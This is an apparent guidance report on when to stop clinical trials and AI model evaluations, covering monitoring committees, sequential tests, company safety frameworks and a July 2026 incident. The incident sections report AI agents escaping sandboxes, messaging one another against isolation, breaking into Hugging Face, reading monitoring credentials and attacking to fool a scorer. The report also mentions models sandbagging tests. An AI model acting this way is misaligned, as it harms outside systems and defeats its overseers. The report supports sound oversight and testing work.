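The company paying for a trial, its sponsor, has a stake in the outcome, so large trials often give the interim results to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews them and advises whether to continue. The idea goes back to a 1967 report to the US National Heart Institute. The report questioned whether people closely involved in a trial could judge its emerging results objectively.

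A committee typically has three to nine outside members, mostly doctors in the relevant specialty, with one or two statisticians and sometimes an ethicist. The sponsor usually helps appoint them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) that members have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from pay for committee work. People known for strong views on the treatment are also usually unsuitable. The guidance is still a draft, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness.

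The committee's members agree a written charter before the first interim analysis, ideally before the trial enrols anyone. The charter sets out what they will see, when they will meet and what they may recommend. Sponsor staff can attend an open session about recruitment and data quality. The committee then discusses the comparison between groups in a closed session, joined only by the independent statistician who prepared the comparison.

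The sponsor stays out of that session because people who know which way a trial is going may run it differently, for example by changing whom they recruit or how they analyse the data. Staying out also helps if another company's trial reveals a problem with a similar drug and the sponsor may need to change its own protocol. If it hasn't seen its interim results, no one will suspect that it tailored the change to them.

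The committee advises the sponsor, which makes the decision, probably mainly because the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial. The sponsor also deals with the regulator and has to carry out any change at every hospital involved. The committee may recommend continuing the trial, modifying it, suspending enrolment or stopping it. It gives the sponsor only the minimum data needed to judge a proposed change. Sponsors almost always accept the recommendation.

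### Less proof for harm than for benefit

Committees usually need weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Continuing a trial of a drug that appears to work delays a good treatment but produces better evidence for future patients. If the drug appears to kill people, continuing exposes more participants to it, and they gain nothing from having the danger established beyond doubt. A harm boundary might therefore allow a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 2.5% for a benefit boundary.

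However, repeated safety checks produce false alarms, just as repeated checks for benefit do, and a false alarm can end the development of a useful drug. The FDA also describes an exception for when a drug seems to be helping with the main disease but a possible side effect emerges. The committee may then reasonably want a more precise estimate of the harm before weighing it against the benefit.

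### CAST: a harm nobody expected

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in people who had survived a heart attack and had irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and the drugs suppressed these beats. Some doctors thought it unethical to withhold them. The investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they proposed testing only for benefit.

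The monitoring board tightened the test for benefit and, in September 1988, approved a plan with a matching boundary for harm. It then looked at the data with the groups labelled X and Y. Three of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, against 19 of 571 in group Y. The z-score of −3.43 would have crossed the plan's boundary of −3.22, but that boundary was not yet in use. With 22 of the expected 425 events recorded, the board decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the drugs.

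By the board's meeting in April 1989, there had been 48 events, 35 of them in group Y. The board asked which group that was and learned it was the one taking the drugs. The z-score was −3.22, past a boundary of −2.97. Members considered whether someone had mislabelled the pills, whether the two groups had differed from the start, and whether only one kind of patient was being harmed. None of these explained the result, and the trial stopped using encainide and flecainide.

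According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Arrhythmia deaths and cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count of deaths as 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. Moricizine seemed safe at first, so the investigators continued with it in a second trial, for which the board set significance levels of 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit. That trial ended in 1991, after 15 events on moricizine and 3 on placebo in the first two weeks of treatment.

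It is still hard to say whether the board was right to wait in 1988. Between its two meetings there were 16 more events on the drugs and 10 more on placebo, so the early ratio of 19 to 3 had pointed in the right direction but greatly exaggerated the danger. Waiting gave the board a result that sceptical doctors would accept, but in those seven months there were six more events on the drugs than on placebo. The University of Washington slides instead criticise the board's decision to keep itself blind to which group was which, which left its members debating what they would do about a result in either direction when the data pointed in only one.

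CAST also shows how a stopped trial can influence practice beyond what it tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that the result justified a prominent warning for heart attack patients, but argues that doctors then wrongly extended the finding to people with quite different heart conditions.

### TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474: when one event is the warning

Statistical boundaries need a reasonable number of events, but the first human trial of a drug involves only a few healthy volunteers, and a single bad reaction may be the only warning. The volunteers' protection depends on the size, order and spacing of the doses.

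On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The investigators had calculated the starting dose as a fraction of the level that seemed harmless in animals, according to the review *TGN1412*. Within minutes, all six began having a severe immune reaction. *Living in LALA land* reports that they all needed intensive care and survived, but some had permanent injuries.

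No rule for reviewing results could have helped much, because the men had received the drug at almost the same time. If the investigators had dosed one man and waited, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. An expert group made 22 recommendations, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007.

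The failure in Rennes, France, in January 2016 was different because the warning came between doses and staff continued dosing anyway. Volunteers were taking repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like compounds. One of them went into hospital with neurological symptoms, and the next morning staff gave the others in his group another dose. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that the hospitalized man died a week after he was admitted.

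At that point, nobody could be sure the drug had caused the stroke, since a healthy person can have one by coincidence. But a delay of a day or two would have done the trial very little harm. A sensible rule is to pause as soon as such an event occurs and investigate the cause during the pause. The EMA revised its guideline after the death, and the new version took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

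### Reports and clinical holds

In the United States, a safety signal can also trigger legal reporting deadlines. Under section 312.32 of the federal drug regulations, a sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of first learning of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. For other serious and unexpected suspected reactions, and for other findings that suggest a significant risk to participants, the limit is 15 calendar days. The sponsor must also send those reports to every investigator using the drug.

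The 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies for reporting, so a slow internal review can delay it. The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, a date that is much harder to dispute.

The FDA notes that a committee may reasonably need more evidence to recommend ending a trial than a sponsor needs to report a possible risk. If participants face an immediate hazard, the sponsor should change the trial at once, without waiting for the FDA's approval. Under section 312.56, a sponsor that finds its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected trials within five working days.

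The FDA can also impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress. Section 312.42 lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury and too little information to assess the risk. Unless the danger is immediate and serious, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. During a hold on a running trial, investigators may not give the drug to new participants and must take existing participants off it, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as testing a higher dose.

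To end a hold, the sponsor corrects the problems the FDA has identified and sends a complete response. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, either lifting the hold or explaining why it remains. The sponsor can't resume until the FDA allows it, even if the FDA misses that deadline, whereas a new trial may generally begin after 30 days if the FDA hasn't objected.

### Do trials stopped early exaggerate?

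A trial is more likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance favours the drug. If it stops then, it reports the lucky result and never collects the later data that would have diluted it. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the 2009 protocol for a large review of such trials, calls this stopping at a "random high".

In a 2010 review, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. So if completed trials showed that a drug cut heart attacks by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and it appeared whether or not the investigators had used a formal stopping rule.

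Statisticians who defended early stopping replied that comparing stopped trials with completed ones was itself biased. Trials that run to completion are disproportionately those whose early results, by chance, made the drug look less effective than it is, so they understate its effect.

A simple calculation shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a trial has about a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and one interim look at the halfway stage, using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 2.80. About 31% of such trials stop at that look, and on average they overstate the true effect by 50%. The other 69% understate it by about 11%, so the average overstatement across all the trials is only about 8%. Combining every trial of a drug therefore gives roughly the right answer, but someone who reads only the one that stopped early, usually the one in the news, can be badly misled.

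A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, with an odds ratio of 2.24 in favour of the procedure. Ciolino and colleagues report that the ratio was 2.28 when the analysis included all 221 patients already enrolled. The trial is sometimes used as a reassuring example of early stopping, but most of the patients in the second analysis were also in the first, so the ratio could hardly have changed much.

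Stopping early can still be justified. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, by the group that wrote the 2010 review, gives the main reason, which is to avoid denying patients a treatment that works. But a result that has just crossed a stopping boundary is better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

### What carries over to testing AI models

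The statistics apply most directly to uplift studies, which are essentially clinical trials. Testers who check the results after each batch of participants need a stopping boundary for the same reason a drug company does.

Automated capability tests differ from clinical trials because one correctly graded success, such as taking over a simulated network, shows that the model can do it, however many times the testers had already looked at the results. Repeated looks matter when testers are estimating how often the model succeeds, or when they run hundreds of tests and react to the most alarming result. This is one reason stopping criteria for a model test can't simply copy a clinical trial's stopping boundary. Early success rates do tend to be exaggerated, as early trial results are, so a testing body that reports one midway through an evaluation should expect it to fall on retesting.

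The ethics of stopping early carry over much less well to AI testing. Stopping a drug trial ends the participants' exposure to the drug. Testing a model in a sealed environment involves no patients, and the model endangers people mostly if the developer releases it, or if the weights or a working jailbreak leak. So after most capability findings, the closer equivalent of the CAST board's decision is to hold the release while testing continues.

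Control findings are the exception. If an agent has started attacking systems outside its test environment, each further run risks harming someone, so Rennes is the better precedent. The testers should stop all similar runs, even those that look normal, until they know what happened in the first.

Like a trial's monitoring committee, government testers see results early and advise a company that makes the decision. They can't withhold results from the developer as a committee does from a sponsor, because the developer runs its own tests and needs the details to repair a safeguard. A regulator may impose a clinical hold on a sponsor that ignores its committee's warning, but no regulator can stop a release if a developer ignores AISI.

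Another obstacle is that medical committees usually meet once or twice a year, while a model evaluation may last three weeks. The FDA recognises that a full committee may be impractical for a short trial, and suggests planned pauses before each increase in dose, or a single independent monitor. Both would suit AI testing better than a committee. AISI's tiers already provide natural places to pause, and one outside expert with clearance could review the results at each pause within a day.

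## Writing stop criteria for a model test

A reviewer who checks the results at each pause in an evaluation needs clear criteria for stopping. "Stop if the model shows dangerous cyber capability" is too vague, because two competent testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the model had shown it. A usable stop criterion specifies a measured result, how sure the testers must be of it, the action that follows and the person responsible for that action. A testing body might fill in these parts as follows for a cyber evaluation.

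| Measured result | How sure | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model completes a simulated network attack without help in 30% of attempts or more, rather than 5% or fewer | 5% chance of a false alarm, 10% chance of a miss | Begin the third tier of tests and tell the developer | Lead cyber evaluator |
| The model takes over a network with no planted way in, even once | A second evaluator confirms it from the logs | Advise the developer to delay the launch, and continue testing | Head of the testing body |
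| One jailbreak works on at least eight of ten harmful requests that the testers had kept aside | Two experts grade the answers and agree | Send the jailbreak to the developer, and continue testing | Lead safeguards evaluator |
| An agent connects to a machine outside the test network | One automatic alert | Stop all similar runs | Engineer on duty |

Only the last criterion stops any testing. It requires the least proof because a false alarm would waste a few hours of runs, whereas an outsider could lose their network if testers waited for certainty.

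The measured result has to include the test conditions as well as the score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and on how testers prompt it, how they score its answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they choose the samples. A model that fails with a two-hour limit may succeed with ten hours. If the criterion doesn't fix the time limit, the tools and the permitted hints, anyone who dislikes the result can argue that it came from a different test.

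OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule with nearly all of these parts, which the company adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Automatic monitors watch training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The best part of this rule is that pausing is the default, so nobody has to persuade the others before stopping an agent. Its weakness is that three teams share the responsibility, so each may wait for the others to act.

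### One demonstration or a rate

Some results should count after one demonstration, because a single real success shows that the model can do the task. Kaur puts this in terms of odds. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a success one time in 50, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 50. A failure hardly changes the odds when the task is so hard that even a capable model would usually fail.

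Whether the success rate also matters depends mostly on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. If attempts take little time or money and nobody notices the failures, the attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A threshold of 30% would be far too lenient here. The rate matters much more if each failure sets off an alarm or wastes weeks of laboratory work. Some results are rates by definition, such as the share of harmful requests a safeguard blocks or the uplift a model gives novices.

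A single grading error can trigger a criterion based on one demonstration. If testers run 500 automated attempts and the grader wrongly passes one failure in 200, they should expect two or three false successes even if the model can't do the task. A person should therefore confirm a success from the logs before it counts, and the testers should reproduce it if they can do that safely.

### A sequential test, worked

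When a result must be measured as a rate, the simplest criterion is a count, such as two successes in ten attempts. Suppose a 5% success rate is acceptable and a 30% rate is dangerous. The two-in-ten rule would then raise a false alarm 8.6% of the time and miss a dangerous model 15% of the time.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does better. After each attempt, the testers ask how much more likely that outcome would be if the true rate were 30% than if it were 5%. A success is six times as likely. A failure is only 0.74 times as likely. They keep a running score by adding the natural logarithms of these ratios:

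- a success adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79
- a failure adds ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31

The permitted error rates set two bounds on the score. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the upper bound is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and the lower bound is ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The testers take the agreed action if the score reaches the upper bound, clear the task if it falls to the lower one, and otherwise run another attempt.

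Suppose the model fails, succeeds, fails and succeeds again. The score goes from −0.31 to 1.49, 1.18 and 2.97, which is past the upper bound, so the testers act after four attempts. Any two successes in the first four attempts would also take the score past the bound. If the second success comes on the fifth attempt, the score is only 2.67 and testing continues. Eight straight failures bring the score to −2.44 and clear the task. After one early success, the model has to fail 14 times instead of eight to clear it.

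Wald's bounds are slightly stricter than necessary here because the score usually jumps past them instead of landing on them. The actual error rates are about 3% for false alarms and 8% for misses. The test takes 11 attempts on average if the true rate is 5%, and 9 if it is 30%. A fixed-length test would need 16 attempts to stay within the same error limits.

Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack in one of ten attempts in July. Under this rule, the verdict would have depended on when that success came. If it came in the first eight attempts, the score after ten would be −0.96 and the testers would continue testing. If it came on the ninth or tenth, they would have cleared the task after eight failures and never seen the model succeed.

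That is less of a flaw than it looks, because the test only has to separate 5% from 30%. It clears a model with a true rate of 10% roughly four times out of five. If a 10% success rate would be dangerous, the testers need to replace 30% with 10% in the formula and accept a much longer test. Choosing the two rates is a judgment about risk, so it should be made by someone responsible for the outcome rather than whoever writes the analysis code.

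The criterion also needs a maximum number of attempts, and a default action if the test reaches it, because scores can stay between the bounds for a long time. Testers often launch attempts in parallel, and they should score them in the order of launch because successful attempts may finish sooner than failures that run until the time limit. Testing more tasks also makes a false alarm more likely. If a model has a true success rate of 5% on each of 40 separate tasks, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will raise a false alarm.

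Testers who want to check their estimate of the success rate after every question can use a confidence sequence, a running interval that keeps its stated error rate whenever they stop. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines one with predictions based on older models' results to reduce the number of questions. For an uplift study, *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a way to adapt an ordinary fixed-size test. At each look, the investigators calculate the probability that the planned test would find an effect at its full sample size if there were no real effect in the remaining data. They stop once that probability is high enough.

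### What a run of failures leaves open

If a model fails every attempt, the highest true success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of attempts, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty straight failures still allow a true rate near 10%. The approximation is rough for eight failures, where the exact limit is 31%. So a model that the sequential test has cleared could still have a success rate well above 5%. Testers would need 59 straight failures to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

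When harms are rare, a test soon needs an impractical number of prompts. Kaur considers a test of 520 passive prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and asks whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A result with no harmful answers is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely separates them. A more discriminating test helps far more than a longer one. Suppose that an expert attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If that attack fails once, it provides as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 passive prompts with no harmful answers.

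These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Eight attempts with the same prompt and tools may all fail for the same reason. If there is a 20% chance that a fault in the setup makes success impossible, a model with a true success rate of 30% has a 25% chance of failing eight times in a row, compared with 6% if the setup is sound. A model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms would have a similar effect. Running more attempts doesn't fix either problem. Testers can vary the prompts and tools, and can first try the setup on a model known to be able to do the task.

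False alarms are easier to control. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms for a similar rule that monitors a system in use. The limit doesn't require attempts to be independent, as long as the chance of a bad event on each attempt, given everything that came before, never exceeds the acceptable rate. To get the same guarantee in the worked example, the testers would raise the upper bound from 2.89 to 3.00. The loss in sensitivity seems small, since two successes in the first three attempts would still trigger the action, though two in four would just miss.

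The error guarantee of Wald's test can fail in practice. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes using the test to decide when a language model's leading answer had settled. The test worked well, but the guarantee did not hold in that setting. A statistician should check the test's assumptions before a testing body relies on the stated error rates.

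Even if every task on the list is clear, the testers may have left a dangerous one off it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop looking. The testers run the system on samples of realistic use and record each new kind of failure. After each sample, they calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure they haven't seen, and they stop when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance. They can check as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checks.

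This limit works better for accidents than for misuse. Attackers deliberately look for rare inputs, so samples of ordinary use are weak evidence of what they will find. The limit also treats all new failures alike, whether the agent deletes a test file or attacks a hospital.

### The EcoHealth condition

Biosafety has a close precedent for a numerical stop criterion, and the dispute over it shows how much the wording matters. In 2014 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study bat coronaviruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the work. That October, the White House paused federal funding for research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In May 2016 NIAID asked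 EcoHealth whether the pause covered its work. EcoHealth was planning to build chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses.

According to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), EcoHealth replied that the viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous and proposed its own stop rule. NIAID accepted the argument and wrote a version of the rule into the grant. If any of the SARS-like or MERS-like chimeras grew more than one log (tenfold) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to "stop all experiments with these viruses" and send the data to two NIAID officials and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

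That was a fairly good criterion, with a number, an action and named recipients, but it later got weaker. NIAID left it out of the 2017 renewal by mistake. When the agency restored it in June 2018, the new text required EcoHealth to notify the two officials "immediately" but no longer required it to stop. The new text also changed the comparison from the parent strain to wild strains.

EcoHealth's report on the following year's work was due by the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth didn't submit it until August 2021, after NIH asked for it. NIH concluded that an experiment in mice had probably passed the tenfold limit and told Congress that EcoHealth had broken the condition. Roll Call reported increases of 1,000 to 10,000 times. NIH has said it does not believe the work was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

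EcoHealth disputed nearly all of this in its reply to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). It said that it had reported the same experiment in April 2018 without objection from NIH, and that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file the later report on time. It also argued that the result was not "virus growth". The laboratory had counted copies of the viral genome, a measure that includes dead and incomplete virus, whereas virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus. The difference had appeared early and disappeared by the end, and the experiment used few mice.

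The scientific argument is reasonable, and the inspector general's auditors did not try to settle it. EcoHealth said its report was late because it had been locked out of the system, but HHS cited logs showing that NIH had never locked it out, and a U.S. House of Representatives (2024) subcommittee report also found that the evidence did not support the claim. NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the two reports described different experiments. The Wuhan laboratory's notebooks might have resolved this, but EcoHealth did not have copies and the institute did not supply them.

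NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in a letter to EcoHealth (NIH, 2022). It restarted the rest in 2023 without the work on hybrid coronaviruses (*NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago*, Science). HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it for five years in January 2025.

NIH shares the blame for the breakdown. The auditors agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report isn't immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had set a deadline or procedure for that notification. NIH's own rules required it to follow up on the missing report within 30 days, but it took nearly two years. Members of Congress complained in *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022) that EcoHealth's proposal had not specified how it would evaluate the viruses' ability to cause disease. NIH could have required that detail before approving the work.

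Testers can avoid most of these problems with little effort. "Completes the attack" needs as exact a definition as "growth" did, including who grades it and at what point in the run. The criteria should give a number of hours instead of saying "immediately". The testing body should keep its own copies of the logs, because a developer or contractor in another country may stop answering. Someone also has to compare each renewed agreement with the last one, because a copying error can remove a criterion. The hardest problem is that the organisation measuring the virus also decided whether the result was worth reporting. Government testers have an advantage here as long as they run the tests themselves.

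### What the companies have promised

Developers have their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to define the level at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies. That count predates the changes of 2026.

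The table compares the three best-known frameworks, using the latest version of each whose terms are clear. It draws on OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic (2026), which keeps a version history of its policy. For Google DeepMind's approval procedure, it relies on ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

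| Framework | Example of a threshold | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | The company publishes safety goals and reports on risk. It has no general duty to pause. | Anthropic. A trust that helps govern the company can request outside review of the risk reports. |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "Critical" in cyber: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | "High" models need adequate safeguards before deployment. "Critical" models also need them during development. | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
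| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A "critical capability level", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections | No broad deployment without a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable | An internal governance body |

A tester could not apply any of these thresholds directly as a stop criterion. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "hardened". Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI research in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean either that AI doubled overall progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. A government body that wanted to use either threshold would first have to define it as a measurable result, for instance by listing ten systems and stating how many the model must break into.

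Critics have raised the same point about the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the added capability levels and higher security standard in DeepMind's new version, but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. OpenAI's framework may soon change again, as the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

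Anthropic made the largest change. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this included a commitment to pause if the company could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

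Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that evaluations often could not establish clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The first problem had already appeared two weeks earlier, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

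The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly. Others felt misled. One participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could already do.

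A promise to pause at a threshold that nobody can measure isn't worth much, but that is as good a reason to write a better threshold as to drop the promise. The worry about acting alone will be harder to answer, since it applies to any developer that gets a bad result from government testers while its competitors carry on. Testing bodies should probably assume that a company's published framework will not be enough to hold back a release.

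### When a finding should widen the test

Meeting a stop criterion should often lead to more testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears. At that point the testers know that the model produced something dangerous, but not whether a person could use it or how much uplift it would provide. A developer with only that result has to guess whether it is a fluke or a sign of something much worse.

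OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is an example of widening a test. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of internal evaluations it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Without waiting for proof, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued to evaluate the model, and planned tests with government agencies and outside organisations. By September 1 it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. If it had ended the evaluation on August 7, it would have known only that the model might be dangerous.

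However, there is a serious case for ending a test early. Further runs add to the dangerous material the testers hold, and they have little benefit once the evidence justifies the strongest action available.

The EcoHealth condition originally required a stop because further experiments would have meant growing more of the virus, which was itself the danger. A model's capability, by contrast, already exists when testers find it, and another test doesn't usually increase it. Continuing is therefore the better default after a capability finding, provided that further runs can't harm anyone outside the test and that some possible result would change what the developer or the government does next.

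The second condition also helps testers decide what to run. After a model completes a simulated attack, they might first repeat it with different prompts to see whether the success was a fluke. They could then remove the hints to see how much the model relied on them, and switch on the safeguards to see whether the public could get the same result. If the safeguards block every attempt, a delay may be unnecessary, and the testers can concentrate on finding jailbreaks. If a novice can repeat the attack on the version planned for release, the testers have enough evidence to advise against the launch, and a longer list of networks the model can break into would add little.

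For control findings, the first condition usually fails, so the runs have to stop. The investigation can continue in simulation, as AISI's did with GPT-6 Astra.

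## The first hours: securing the test and checking the result

OpenAI had three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and none led it to stop its cyber evaluations for more than about two days. The case is unusually well documented, and it is a good guide to what testers should do after a finding because OpenAI handled some of the first hours well and others badly.

### The July 2026 evaluation

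The test used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, contributed less. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

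| Date | Who noticed | What stopped | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training | OpenAI reports no stop | Apparently not the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | Nothing. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue | OpenAI's responders |
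| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 | The server software's developer, on July 6 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines | Law enforcement, and the public on July 16 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |

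The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart on July 7. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

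The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They could already produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

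That differs from OpenAI's first explanation, given on July 21, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Early explanations are often incomplete, so testers should be slow to restart an evaluation even when they think they know what went wrong.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that METR's team was too small, that OpenAI had set the scope and could redact the report, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions. The counts of agents and messages seem reliable because OpenAI supplied a large record of the message board. But METR did not assess OpenAI's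 response, so the account of the June 27 decision and the July 19 delay comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

### The first actions, in order

If a test may be harming someone, testers should first stop the runs involved by cutting the network connection, freezing the machines instead of deleting them, and blocking new launches. Stopping every run is hard. OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the company didn't fully block new ExploitGym runs until July 20. On July 23 it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still running. A testing body therefore needs an up-to-date list of every running copy of a model. After a capability or safeguard finding, it can usually skip the shutdown and start with the logs.

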